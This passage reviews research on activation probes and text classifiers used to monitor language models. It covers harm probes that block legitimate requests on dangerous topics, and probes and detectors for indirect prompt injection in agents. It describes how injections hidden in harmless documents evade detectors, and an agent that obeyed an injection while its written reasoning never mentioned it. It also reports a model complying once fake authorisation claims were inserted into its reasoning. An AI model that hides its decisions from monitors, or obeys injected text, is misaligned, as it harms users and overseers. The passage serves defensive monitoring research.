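Schwarz also tried two methods that find their directions from a separate collection of about 4,000 labelled requests, in 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories, instead of from AdvBench or the matched pairs. One of them, the whitened mean difference, adjusts the difference of averages for how much each part of the activation varies within a class. It had an AUROC of 0.945 to 0.974 on the primary pairs and put every pair in the right order.

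An example with made-up numbers shows how this can help. Suppose the first component of an activation measures how dangerous the topic is, and the second measures whether the request asks for something harmful. Harmful requests average (6, 1) and harmless ones average (2, 0), so the difference between the averages is (4, 1), which mostly measures topic. Within each class, the first component varies a lot, with a variance of 16, while the second has a variance of 0.25. Dividing each component of the difference by its variance gives (0.25, 4), which mostly measures whether the request asks for something harmful.

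| Request | Activation | Difference of averages | Adjusted for variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, dangerous topic | (6, 1) | 25 | 5.5 |
| Harmless, dangerous topic | (6, 0) | 24 | 1.5 |
| Harmful, milder topic | (2, 1) | 9 | 4.5 |

A threshold of 3 on the adjusted score classifies all three correctly, which no threshold on the original score can do. But the adjustment works only if topics vary within each class. In AdvBench and Alpaca, the topics within each class are similarly dangerous, so topic would keep most of its weight.

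With thresholds set on the reference collection, the two methods caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests in the primary group and blocked 13% to 26% of the harmless ones. This is much better than the original probes, but the methods still blocked far more harmless requests than on the reference collection, where the same thresholds blocked one in 479. On the other groups, the methods blocked fewer harmless requests (5% to 14%) but caught only 56% to 91% of the harmful ones. Schwarz picked these two methods because they already ranked the pairs well, so the results may somewhat overstate how well they work. The data, prompt format and pooling rule all changed together, so it is impossible to tell which change helped most.

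### How far the pairs can be trusted

The pairs are synthetic and in English, each request stands alone, and no second person checked the labels. A language model used as a second judge agreed with 94.2% of the labels, and excluding the disputed pairs changed no AUROC by more than 0.023. However, it rated the two requests in a pair as framed alike only 72% of the time. Two of the five models had been modified by their publishers to remove refusals, but both the full and the mixed results include modified and unmodified models. Each training set had only 200 requests, and a larger set might have produced better probes from the same contrast.

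The requests in the primary group are 20 to 38 words long, longer than a typical AdvBench instruction. Schwarz's pooling rule takes the maximum score over all tokens, so the extra length may have raised the scores of both requests in a pair. This would inflate the share of harmless requests blocked, but it wouldn't explain the low AUROC, since harmful and harmless requests have similar lengths.

Balani and Panda (2026) test probes on human-written prompts in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*. They trained a logistic regression probe to separate XSTest's harmless prompts from its 200 similar harmful ones. The probe got an AUROC of 0.997 on held-out English prompts, almost the same as for separating AdvBench from Alpaca. The best layer was the 23rd of 28 in a Qwen model, compared with the 13th for AdvBench and Alpaca, which suggests that the model needs more processing to make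 the finer distinction.

The finer distinction was also less robust to translation. Balani and Panda applied the English probes to machine translations in nine languages. The probe for AdvBench and Alpaca kept an AUROC of at least 0.977 on the Qwen model. The XSTest probe stayed above 0.93 in six languages but fell to 0.79 in Swahili and Telugu and 0.56 in Amharic. Measured translation quality doesn't fully explain the drop, since it was similar for Telugu and Vietnamese, and the probe's AUROC fell by only 0.02 in Vietnamese. But the quality measure covers the text as a whole, so it could miss the loss of a double meaning, such as "kill" in "kill a process", that decides whether an XSTest prompt is harmless.

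A better probe cannot settle some cases, because the right answer depends on facts outside the text. The same request for a working exploit may come from an authorised tester or from a thief who claims to be one. Schwarz therefore labels only what a request says and suggests that services check authorisation separately. Claims of authorisation can also change how the model responds. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) inserted text into the reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, to argue that a harmful request was benign, for example because the user was an authorised safety auditor. The model then complied with 6 of 10 requests it had been refusing, and with 5 of 10 in a repeat of the test.

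### Trigger words and familiar phrasing

A probe can also mistake features other than topic for harm. Wang and colleagues looked for such shortcuts, first by testing probes on data from new sources. They trained the probes with Alpaca as the harmless class and either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions as the harmful one. Accuracy was about 99% or higher on new examples from the same sources. It fell by 4 to 21 percentage points on Dolly, another harmless collection, and by 56 to 99 points on the harmful collections AdvBench and HarmBench. (The paper's text gives the overall range as 15 to 99.) A probe on the largest Llama model classified only 0.4% of AdvBench requests as harmful.

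A probe that had learned nothing would do better than that, so this one must have learned a pattern that gives wrong answers on AdvBench. The two harmful training collections consist mainly of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mainly of instructions. The probe may have learned to classify questions as harmful and instructions as safe. That would also explain why it did fairly well on Dolly, which contains many harmless instructions.

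Wang and colleagues ran three tests for such shortcuts. The first, described earlier, compared the probes with word-counting classifiers, but it did not show whether the probes used the same cues.

In a second, more direct test, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless but kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes trained on the original prompts still labelled 63% to 92% of these harmless versions as harmful. GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless versions without changing their meaning. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the share of altered AdvBench prompts that the probe correctly labelled harmless rose from 21% to 96%. The probe was therefore responding largely to phrasing, at least on prompts with nothing harmful in them. Rephrasing may also have made the prompts sound more like those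 in Alpaca, which would also be an effect of style.

For the third test, Wang and colleagues used the harmless XSTest prompts, such as the one about killing a Python process. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of them, which suggests that the probes also respond to trigger words.

Schwarz's probes were trained on a similar contrast but flagged at most 1.2% of the same prompts. Wang and colleagues read the last token at the last layer, while Schwarz pooled over the whole request at a layer chosen for each model. Schwarz also set the threshold near the low end of the AdvBench scores, while Wang and colleagues used a standard classifier, which puts its boundary between the two classes. A prompt with one alarming word could easily fall between those two thresholds, so that only Wang and colleagues' probe would flag it.

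A probe can do well on XSTest and still block legitimate work on dangerous topics. The Llama probe that flagged none of the 250 XSTest prompts blocked 69 of the 70 legitimate requests in Schwarz's primary group. A request to "kill" a computer program uses an alarming word for a harmless task, whereas malware analysis is legitimate work on a dangerous subject. A monitor needs separate tests for alarming words and for dangerous subjects.

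### Conversations full of dangerous terms

Dangerous terms can appear throughout a long, legitimate expert conversation. The pooling rules that find a short harmful passage make false alarms more likely in these conversations because they respond to the highest scores. Google's moving-average probe had this problem with harmless cybersecurity conversations. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) tried to make a probe require more evidence before it raises an alarm. They note that an earlier Anthropic probe still gave false alarms even though its training data included plenty of harmless technical text.

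He and colleagues start from the 16-token averages of probe scores used in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++*. During training, they score each conversation by the mean of its eight highest averages, which is meant to stop one alarming word from giving the whole conversation a high score. They also penalise the probe for uneven scores within harmless conversations, with more weight on the high-scoring parts. They left harmful conversations out of this penalty because the evidence of harm may be spread out, such as a request near the start and details much later. Including them generally made the probe worse.

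A single high-scoring token can satisfy the eight-window requirement, because neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens. Suppose one token scores 31 and all the others score −1. Each of the 16 windows containing that token averages (31 − 15)/16 = 1, so the eight highest averages are all 1. The penalty for uneven scores addresses this case.

In practice, though, the eight-window rule gave most of the improvement. He and colleagues measured this with a version of AUROC that emphasises low false positive rates. On tests about biological weapons with a Llama model, the score rose from 65.4% with Anthropic's training method to 78.8% with the eight-window rule, and to 82.2% when the penalty was added. The share of harmful conversations caught at a 1% false positive rate rose by 35.55%, probably meaning percentage points. Ordinary AUROC rose only from 97.4% to 98.2%.

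These tests mix many kinds of harmless conversation, so He and colleagues also tested trigger words directly. They had a language model write harmless prompts, including crossword clues, spelling corrections and requests about memes, around 64 terms such as the names of dangerous pathogens and toxins. They kept the 448 prompts that a second model rated as clearly innocent. Every probe did worse on these prompts than on the ordinary tests. On these prompts, the new method's ordinary AUROC was higher than that of Anthropic's method by 1.5 percentage points on Llama and 2.7 points on a Qwen model. The corresponding gains on the main biology tests were only 0.8 and 0.7 points, so the method seems to help with trigger words in particular, though it doesn't remove the problem. A language model fine-tuned as a classifier lost about as much accuracy on these prompts, so reliance on keywords isn't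 limited to small probes.

Harmless chemistry questions from real chatbot users are closer to the work that a monitor should allow. On these questions, the new method raised the low-false-positive score by 4 to 8 points on all three models, for instance from 63.9% to 68.0% on Llama. It did slightly worse than Anthropic's method on ChemPile, a collection of chemistry texts.

In chemistry, reading the output of the MLP blocks instead of the residual stream raised the probe's score by 7 to 12 points, while the new training method added only 2 to 3. In biology, the best place to read varied between models. Many of the probes in this report read the residual stream, so some of their errors might disappear if they read a different part of the same model.

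He and colleagues report that their probe still fails on conversations dense with technical terms. In one failure, a player asked for advice on *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a disease, and most of the probes treated the conversation as harmful. Each part of such a conversation sounds dangerous, and only the fact that it is about a game shows that it is harmless. Requiring sustained evidence by averaging over more text can suppress the effect of a stray word, but it doesn't help when harmless talk sounds dangerous throughout.

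### Degrees of harm

All these tests divide requests into two classes, but real requests also differ in how harmful they are. To study this, Reblitz-Richardson wrote requests in five steps of increasing severity, with similar wording at each step. In one illustration, the user asks for help with:

1. setting a monthly budget
2. moving money between the user's own accounts to avoid a fee
3. splitting cash deposits to stay below the reporting threshold
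4. hiding business income from the tax authority
5. laundering the proceeds of an illegal sale.

If a probe's score rose steadily along this ladder, a service could choose how much risk to accept by moving the threshold. If the score jumped at one step, moving the threshold would have little effect except near the jump.

Reblitz-Richardson measured refusals on the ladder, and they didn't rise steadily. OLMo-3-7B, an open model, refused 0%, 17%, 0%, 17% and 17% of the requests at the five steps. These rates suggest that each step had very few requests, and the model refused too rarely to show much about how it represents severity. GPT-OSS-20B usually either refused or complied, with only 5.6% of the harmful requests falling in the middle range between the two.

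Refusing is a yes-or-no decision, so a model can refuse abruptly even if its internal estimate of harm rises smoothly. The refusal rates therefore don't show whether a harm probe's score would rise gradually along the ladder. Training the probe on pure classes doesn't ensure a gradual rise, because the training data covers only the two ends of the ladder.

An experiment on Llama 3.1 8B gives some evidence about small changes in severity, though it measured the model's refusal signal, not a harm probe. Reblitz-Richardson took 36 pairs of requests that differed slightly in severity, near the point where the model refuses about half the time, and copied activations from one request in each pair to the other. At the 16th layer, copying from the more harmful request raised the refusal signal by 0.142, while copying from the less harmful one lowered it by only 0.014, which was indistinguishable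 from no change. Removing harmful content at earlier layers did lower the signal, which suggests that refusal is largely determined by the time the model reaches the 16th layer. A probe that reads this signal late in the network could therefore respond when a request becomes slightly worse but not when it becomes slightly milder.

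## Does an agent monitor detect injected text or the agent's decision to obey it?

Whether an agent should follow an instruction depends on who gave it as well as what it says. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that finds a request to delete a database in an email it is summarising. The user could legitimately ask for the same deletion, but the email's sender can't. An indirect prompt injection is an attack that puts instructions into material the agent reads during a task, such as an email, a web page or a calendar entry.

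Test runs with such attacks fall into three groups. In clean runs, the agent reads no injected text. In attacked-but-safe runs, it reads the text but carries on with the user's task. In unsafe runs, it obeys the text. A detector of exposure to injected text should flag the last two groups, while a detector of commitment to obeying it should flag only the last. An attack can also fail because the agent never opens the email containing the injected text. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) labels these runs separately, since researchers can't tell from them whether the agent can resist.

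Whether a monitor detects injected text or the decision to obey it matters most for agents that usually resist. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, tested eight models on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. With the large model GLM-5.2, the injected text reached the agent in 39,800 runs. The attack succeeded in 0.4% of these runs, and the agent completed the user's task in 87%. A monitor that stopped this agent at every exposure would interrupt about 250 runs for each attack it prevented. With the much smaller Qwen3-8B, 24% of the attacks succeeded, so the monitor would interrupt only about four runs per prevented attack.

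### A probe trained on unsafe runs can learn exposure

In *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, Sinha (2026) tested whether probes can tell the three groups apart, using Qwen 2.5 7B on AgentDojo's office tasks. In one case, the user asks when the next yoga class is, and the calendar contains an instruction to send an email first. Each run has three steps, ending with the tool call the model chooses. A run counts as unsafe if that call uses a tool the injected task requires, such as one that sends an email or deletes a file. Sinha paired each of 40 user tasks with each of six injected tasks, and also ran each user task without an attack. This gave 141 unsafe runs, 99 attacked-but-safe runs and 40 clean runs.

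The first probe was trained to separate the 141 unsafe runs from the other 139. It ranked every attacked-but-safe run above every clean one, an AUROC of 1.000 for detecting exposure to injected text. But its AUROC for telling unsafe runs from attacked-but-safe ones was only 0.629, or 0.672 when Sinha used just the two steps before the tool call.

At its standard threshold, the probe flagged all 141 unsafe runs before the unsafe call, but it also flagged all 99 runs that were attacked but stayed safe and 18 of the 40 clean runs. A test with only unsafe runs would have made the probe look like a perfect early warning.

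A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose exposure adds a vector *e* of length 10 to the activation, and commitment adds a vector *c* of length 1 at right angles to it. The unsafe runs average *e* + *c*. The other runs average 0.71*e*, because 99 of the 139 contain injected text. The difference is 0.29*e* + *c*, which gives these scores:

| Run | Activation | Unsafe against all others | Unsafe against attacked but safe |
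|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacked but safe | *e* | 29 | 0 |
| Unsafe | *e* + *c* | 30 | 1 |

The first probe separates exposed runs from clean ones by a wide margin, but commitment changes its score by only 1. If the strength of the exposure signal varied by 10% from run to run, the score would vary by about 3, enough to hide the effect of commitment. The second probe is built by comparing only runs that contain injected text, so exposure cancels out.

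Sinha retrained the probes on this second contrast, using only activations from before the tool call. The same type of probe improved from 0.672 to 0.763, and a logistic regression probe reached 0.853. Some of the improvement to 0.853 comes from the fitting method, but Sinha used only the simpler probe on the mixed contrast, so the results don't show how well logistic regression would have done there.

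Each user task appears in six attacked runs, so a probe can score higher by recognising tasks on which the model tends to obey injected instructions. When Sinha put all runs of the same user task in either the training set or the test set, the logistic probe's AUROC fell to 0.795. The probe doesn't seem to depend on recognising the injected tasks, since it scored between 0.81 and 0.95 when each of the six was held out in turn.

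A classifier that uses only the words in the context did equally well, with an AUROC of 0.855, or 0.780 with related tasks kept together. This makes sense because Sinha ran the model without random sampling, so the text fully determined what the model would do. The activations may make the relevant information easier to extract, but they contain nothing that the model didn't compute from the text. The activation probe was clearly better than this classifier for exposure, at 1.000 against 0.790.

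Sinha also asked Qwen to rate how likely it was that the context contained an injection and how likely it was to comply. Its ratings were good at detecting injections (AUROC 0.985) but poor at predicting its own compliance (AUROC 0.615).

At a threshold that catches 90% of the unsafe runs, the retrained logistic probe also flags 34% of the runs that were attacked but stayed safe. Its training data included no clean runs, and Sinha didn't measure its false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic.

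### The same contrast teaches different things on different models

Sinha repeated the experiment with Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B. In the table, "mixed" means training to distinguish unsafe runs from all others, and "exposed only" means training to distinguish unsafe runs from runs that were attacked but stayed safe. All commitment scores come from before the tool call, and the last two columns show results with related tasks kept together.

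| Model | Exposure, mixed | Commitment, mixed | Commitment, exposed only | Exposed only, related tasks together | Word-based classifier, related tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.000 | 0.672 | 0.853 | 0.795 | 0.780 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.282 | 0.835 | 0.896 | 0.856 | 0.806 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.957 | 0.785 | 0.912 | 0.905 | 0.905 |

On OLMo, the mixed contrast produced a probe that detects both exposure and commitment. On Mistral, it produced a probe that detects commitment fairly well but ranks exposure backwards. About 72% of the time, a clean run scored above one in which the agent resisted an attack, so a monitor using this probe would tend to flag the clean run first.

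The mix of runs could explain part of the difference between Mistral and Qwen. Attacked-but-safe runs make up 71% of the comparison class for Qwen and 89% for Mistral, and in the worked example, a larger share gives exposure less weight in the probe. But the share for OLMo is 87%, almost the same as for Mistral, and OLMo's probe still tends to rank exposed runs above clean ones. The models must therefore also differ in how they represent these situations. Mistral's activations may be further from those of a clean run when it resists an injection than when it obeys. The vector from resisting to obeying would then point partly back towards clean inputs. Sinha's experiments don't test this.

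The results come from one author, three small models and one benchmark. The runs have three steps, so a warning can come at most two steps early. Sinha labelled them by the model's next action without letting the agent continue in a live environment. The attacks were not designed to evade the probes. The exact AUROCs could easily be different for larger agents on longer tasks. The case for testing the three groups separately is stronger because it follows from how the classes overlap, and the Mistral results show that even the sign of the exposure score can be wrong.

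### The agent may not have decided yet

A probe can predict commitment only as far as something already settles the outcome. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, measured how much is settled when the agent first reads the injected text. They replayed AgentDojo runs up to that point and then let the agent continue four or eight times from the same state. If *p* is the share of continuations in which the agent obeys from a given state, and *m* is the average of *p* over all states, the share of the outcome's variance that is fixed at reading time is

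*V* = Var(*p*) / (*m*(1 − *m*)).

Suppose there are two equally common states. If the agent always obeys in one and never in the other, *V* is 1, and a monitor could in principle predict every outcome. If it obeys 90% of the time in one state and 10% in the other, *V* is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64. Even a perfect monitor of the state would then have an AUROC of only 0.90, because the outcome also depends on what the agent does afterwards.

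For Qwen3-8B, *V* was 0.91 without written reasoning and 0.62 when the model reasoned before acting. Less was settled from the start in other models, with *V* at 0.74 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.52 for Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning. Reasoning lowered the rate at which Qwen3-8B obeyed from 42% to 32%, but raised Gemini's from 62% to 80%. The models that Sinha tested don't write long reasoning before they act, so their actions may be easier to predict early than those of current agents that do.

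Jia and colleagues then cut the reasoning off partway and let the agent continue. In the banking tasks, some variance in whether the agent obeyed remained after it had read the injection. The first 30% of the reasoning determined about a third of that variance, and the first 70% determined 62%. A monitor that waits for some of the reasoning can therefore predict the outcome better, though it has to interpret the reasoning correctly. The agent discussed the injection early in most of the runs where it obeyed and in nearly half of those where it resisted, so an early mention shows that the agent noticed the injection but is weak evidence of whether it will obey.

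The agent's written reasoning can also omit the decision. In one banking run, the reasoning was about finding last month's bill and never mentioned a password. The agent then followed the injection and changed the account password, and it did so again in all four continuations from that point. All six monitors that read the reasoning scored this run near zero. Activation probes may not solve this problem, since Jia and colleagues found no significant difference between them and a word-based classifier in the first fifth of the reasoning.

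Random variation also affects the labels. When the models used reasoning, two runs from the same state ended the same way only 65% to 94% of the time, depending on the model and task. A researcher who labels each state "safe" or "unsafe" from a single run will mislabel some of them, which makes a commitment probe harder to train and its test score harder to interpret.

Yu and colleagues trained a probe on whether a piece of text is an instruction or data. For example, "Calculate 24 plus 76" is an instruction after "Execute this request" and data after "Summarize this note". Quotation marks were linked to data in training, and the test reversed this link, but the probe still had an AUROC of 0.924 on Qwen 2.5 7B. They then applied the corresponding direction, without retraining, to 96 AgentDojo runs in which the agent obeyed the injected text and 96 in which it resisted. The AUROC was close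 to chance in the early layers, 0.817 at layer 12 and 0.835 at layer 24. This is fairly good for a direction built without examples of agents obeying attacks, and it fits the idea that agents obey injected text when they treat it as an instruction.

In a separate test, Yu and colleagues took pairs of prompts that called for different tools and swapped the part of the activation along this direction. Between layers 18 and 22, the swap changed the model's choice of tool in 82% to 98% of cases, but between layers 8 and 16 it never did. A probe at layer 12 can therefore predict obedience fairly well from a signal that has little direct effect on the choice of tool at that layer.

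### What exposure probes are good for

Exposure is easier to detect than commitment, and researchers have worked on it for longer. *Get my drift?* (2024) describes a probe that compares a model's activations before and after it reads outside text, and learns to separate clean texts from those with an injected task. Dong and colleagues' probes label a turn by whether the latest tool result contains an injection, regardless of what the agent does next. Their AUROCs were between 0.934 and 0.979 on eight models, the largest with 2.8 trillion parameters. (A later section covers how well such probes carry over to new datasets.)

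On Qwen3-8B, Dong and colleagues also trained a probe to predict whether the attack would eventually succeed. Its AUROC ranged from 0.825 to 0.891 across test sets, compared with 0.959 to 0.976 for the exposure probe. Even these lower scores for the success probe may overstate how well it predicts commitment, because the negative examples include turns with no injected text. As in Sinha's mixed contrast, a probe can classify some examples correctly just by detecting exposure.

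An exposure alarm is still useful if the response to it does little harm. Dong and colleagues used theirs to insert a short reminder at the start of the agent's reasoning, telling it not to carry out tasks that come from tool results. On some of the hardest attacks, this cut the attack success rate against Qwen3-8B from 47.2% to 2.9%. The model completed 69% of clean tasks with this defence, 66% with no defence and 54% when it got the reminder on every turn. If the agent would have resisted anyway, a reminder does far less damage than blocking the task.

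A probe can separate clean inputs from attacked ones without responding to anything hostile. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested a probe on an agent that reads screenshots of web pages. The probe separated clean screenshots from ones containing a malicious banner with an AUROC of 0.998. They then replaced the banner's words with gibberish, keeping its position, font and colour. The probe separated these harmless screenshots from clean ones equally well, and its AUROC for telling malicious banners from gibberish ones was 0.489, about chance. Blank coloured rectangles scored much lower, so the probe was mostly detecting a banner with writing on it.

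Malicious banners tended to score higher than banners with ordinary instructions, with an AUROC of 0.718, so the probe may have picked up some of the meaning. However, Li and colleagues used one model with 7 billion parameters and only 20 test runs, with just five harmless instructions for comparison. Their result is a reason to add a fourth group of test runs that contain inserted harmless text.

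### How a harmless document can hide an injection

Many services screen incoming material with a separate classifier that reads only the text, not the agent's activations. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) studied three such detectors: ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Prompt-Guard-2. Each scores how likely a text is to be an attack, from 0 to 1. Some of the injected instructions had harmful content, such as a scam. Others had harmless wording but would still override the user's task, for instance by making the model answer in another language.

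ProtectAI-v2 gave the harmlessly worded instructions an average score of 0.523 when they stood alone and 0.070 when they were part of a document. The drop could come from the context the document provides or from the added length, since a short passage can score lower in a long input. To separate the two effects, Biswas surrounded the same instructions with either a coherent harmless document or neutral padding of the same length. At 600 characters, the average score was 0.007 in the document and 0.600 in the padding.

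Both versions contain the same instruction and the same amount of other text, so length alone would have lowered the score equally in both, but it fell only in the document. The padding itself may account for some of the gap by raising the score, since the instruction scores higher with padding than alone. But the padding can't explain the fall from about 0.5 to 0.007, which must come from the document. The effect resembles the example with *h* and *b*, in which benign content subtracts from the harm score.

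Prompt-Guard-2 scored these instructions near zero with either kind of surrounding text. The larger version gave them an average of 0.001 even when they stood alone, so the surrounding text could have done little to lower their scores. The detector did better on injections with harmful content. At a threshold set on ordinary prompts, the larger version missed 22% of them, compared with 69% of injections that only overrode the task.

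Changing the threshold would not fix ProtectAI-v2. On documents with task-overriding instructions, its AUROC was 0.424, slightly worse than guessing, because some harmless documents score very high. When Biswas reset the threshold to flag only 1% of the harmless documents, ProtectAI-v2 missed 99% of these attacks. Biswas also asked a general language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, whether a text contained an injection. It ranked the same kind of input much better, with an AUROC of 0.909, but still missed 80.5% of the attacks because its threshold, transferred from ordinary prompts, was in the wrong place for these documents.

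Biswas also tested which injections worked by asking models to summarize the documents. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the success rate was 38% for attacks that ProtectAI-v2 had missed and 46% for those it had caught, a difference within the margin of error. The detector's decision was therefore a poor predictor of whether the model would obey.

These experiments used one collection of documents and no activation probes. A probe inside the agent might be less affected by a harmless surrounding document, since the agent has to work out which instructions to follow. The high exposure scores on AgentDojo suggest this, because its injections also sit inside emails and other ordinary material. But many of those injections are explicitly labelled, for instance as an important message from the user, and may be easier to detect than the ones Biswas used. To compare the two kinds of detector fairly, researchers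 would have to run an activation probe on Biswas's instructions, in the same documents and with the same padding.

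## Do features and probes survive code-switching?

A harmless document can lower a detector's score for an instruction inside it. Similarly, the words before a noun can change how strongly a model represents the noun's language. A feature for French could therefore become unreliable on a French noun in a Spanish sentence. This wouldn't necessarily affect a probe for another concept, such as whether an answer is correct, so the evidence on language features needs to be treated separately from the evidence on other probes.

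### A French noun in a Spanish sentence

Deng and colleagues found language features using single-language texts in ten languages, then tested them on mixed text. They had GPT-4o write five simple sentences per language, each ending in a noun, and replaced the noun with its equivalent in another language. For example, a Spanish sentence about food might end in "fromage", the French word for cheese. They then measured the features on the final noun, with and without the words before it.

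In Gemma 2 2B, the French feature was weaker on French nouns after a Spanish beginning than on the same nouns alone, and the Korean feature weakened similarly on Korean nouns. The Spanish feature became stronger on both sets of nouns but stayed weaker than on Spanish nouns in the same position. These changes were larger in deeper layers, and for French nouns than for Korean ones.

Whether this weakening is an error depends on what the feature is supposed to mean. If it means "this word is French", it partly misses French words in Spanish sentences, but if it means "this text is in French", it should weaken because the text is mostly Spanish. We can't distinguish the two meanings using texts in a single language, since every word in a French text is French. Deng and colleagues conclude that the features reflect both the word and the surrounding language.

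Five sentences per language is a very small test. A French noun after a French beginning would be a better baseline than a noun on its own, because any preceding text might weaken the feature. The test also doesn't show whether the model computes a weaker French signal or the Spanish context adds a vector that partly cancels it.

Deng and colleagues suggest that French nouns changed more because French is closer to Spanish. Another reason may be that the French and Spanish features overlap. In six layers of the model, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two Spanish features. A feature can rank highly for both languages because its score for each language is its average activation on that language minus its average on the other nine. For example, a feature that averages 9 on French, 9 on Spanish and 0 on the other eight languages would score 9 − 1 = 8 for both.

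The same difficulty affects steering. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) points out that researchers usually fit language directions on translated texts and don't design them for mixed input. Its method instead computes a separate correction from each mixed input.

### Counting features to identify a language

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) uses features to identify the language of a text. It reports 540 language-specific features in Llama 3.2 1B, covering 15 languages. Its classifier counts how often each language's features are active across all tokens and layers, then picks the language with the highest count. On a standard test, it was slightly less accurate than fastText, a widely used program that identifies languages from the text alone.

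They also analysed a German sentence that the classifier got wrong. It is about a Russian chess player and gives her name in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. German features were active in the early layers, but Russian features dominated from the middle layers onwards.

The counting rule favours languages with more features, and Russian had 26 to German's 13. Suppose every feature were active on every token of its own language and on nothing else. A sentence with 20 German tokens and 11 Russian ones would get 20 × 13 = 260 counts for German and 11 × 26 = 286 for Russian. The classifier would call it Russian even though almost two-thirds of its tokens are German. The imbalance would not cause an error on a purely German text. Dividing each count by the language's number of features would correct the error in this example.

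It wouldn't correct features that respond to the wrong text. One of the Russian features that affected the result was active on names, including the parts of the player's name in Latin letters. Andrylie and colleagues called a feature specific to one language if it was active less than half as often in every other language, which allows exceptions like this. The rule also ignores how strongly a feature is active, and one "Japanese" feature was strongly active on parts of Bulgarian words.

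This is a single sentence, so it shows how the classifier can fail but not how often. A classifier that outputs only one language label also cannot indicate that a text contains two languages.

### A language feature rises before an unwanted switch

Models sometimes switch languages by mistake, such as by putting a Chinese word in an English answer. Deng, Wan and colleagues (*SASFT*, 2025) collected such answers from five models in the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They measured the Chinese feature's value before ReLU sets negative values to zero, so they could track it even while the feature was inactive. On average, this value rose over the tokens leading up to the first Chinese one.

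The feature also seems to help cause the switch. When the researchers subtracted its direction from the last layer's output just before the switch, the models switched to Chinese less often. Subtracting an English feature had little effect. The last layer feeds almost directly into the choice of the next token, so it isn't very surprising that removing a Chinese direction there makes Chinese words less likely. The researchers then trained models to keep the feature's activation low when writing in other languages, which usually cut unwanted switches by more than half.

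The result with nouns may arise partly because a language model's later layers prepare the next token. A language feature in those layers may therefore partly reflect the language the model predicts will come next, which is probably Spanish after a French noun in a Spanish sentence. This would also fit the larger changes in deeper layers, though neither study tests the explanation.

There is less evidence that the feature can warn of a switch in advance. The average covers only answers that did switch, so it doesn't show how often the feature rises without a switch. Sinha's agent probe likewise looked like a perfect warning when judged only on unsafe runs. False alarms matter here because unwanted switches are rare. After ordinary fine-tuning, the five models used Chinese in 0.48% to 1.16% of their answers. If 8 answers in 1,000 switch, a detector that catches all of them and flags 1% of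 the rest would raise 8 correct alarms and about 10 false ones.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report by the Qwen team on its own autoencoders, presents the same analysis of five models from the same three families, so it isn't independent confirmation. It adds a case in which a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team ranked the features by strength and found a highly active Chinese-language feature. When they suppressed it, the answer stayed in English.

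### Finding switches in speech

Chi, Aldeneh and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Detection via Language-Selective Dimensions in Speech Foundation Models*, looked for language switches in recordings. They used speech encoders, networks that compute activations for each very short stretch of a recording, called a frame. Using single-language recordings, they picked the few activation components that differed most between two languages, such as 8 of 768 in the encoder Whisper-small. They then took the direction between the two languages' averages and scored activations by their position along it, with zero at the midpoint.

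If this score were averaged over a whole recording, it would have the same problem as the probe *h* − *b*, because a half-English, half-Mandarin recording could score the same as one that resembles neither language. Chi and colleagues avoid this by scoring half-second windows and reporting a switch only if enough windows are mostly in each language. Most windows this short contain only one language, so the detector can use a direction learned from single-language recordings and rarely has to score a mixture.

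The researchers report F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of switches found and is 1.0 for a perfect detector. Whisper-small averaged 0.798 over 14 language pairs, or 0.784 when the researchers tuned the decision rule on only a tenth of the labelled recordings. Two simpler probes identified the language of single-language recordings nearly perfectly, but their F1 for detecting switches with the same window rule was only 0.786 and 0.751.

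These scores are hard to interpret because Chi and colleagues don't give the share of test recordings that contain a switch. If that share is *p*, a detector that flags every recording has an F1 of 2*p*/(1 + *p*), which is 0.67 when half the recordings contain a switch and 0.80 when two-thirds do. An earlier study found switches in 52% of recordings in one collection of Mandarin–English conversations. At that share, flagging every recording would give an F1 of 0.68, while the best detector in the comparison reached 0.772. Dimensions chosen from single-language recordings carry over to mixed ones to some extent, but near-perfect language identification is a poor predictor of how well a detector finds switches.

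### Truthfulness probes on mixed Hindi and English

The main evidence on probes for other concepts is more encouraging. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026) tested probes that detect whether a model has answered a question correctly from a given passage. The mixed text was Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English common in everyday messages in India.

Singh started with 2,242 questions in Hindi and 1,190 in English. To make Hinglish versions of the Hindi items, Singh replaced nouns, verbs and other content words with English translations from a dictionary and kept the Hindi grammar. Singh aimed to replace 40% of the content words in each passage and question, but the actual share depended on which words the dictionary contained. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered all 5,674 items. An answer counted as faithful if its words overlapped enough with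 a reference answer.

Singh trained logistic regression probes on the last token of either the prompt or the answer. The table shows each probe's AUROC on Hinglish.

| Model | Token | Trained on Hinglish | Trained on Hindi | Trained on English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompt | 0.932 | 0.953 | 0.898 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Answer | 0.949 | 0.963 | 0.924 |
| Mistral 7B | Prompt | 0.893 | 0.939 | 0.917 |
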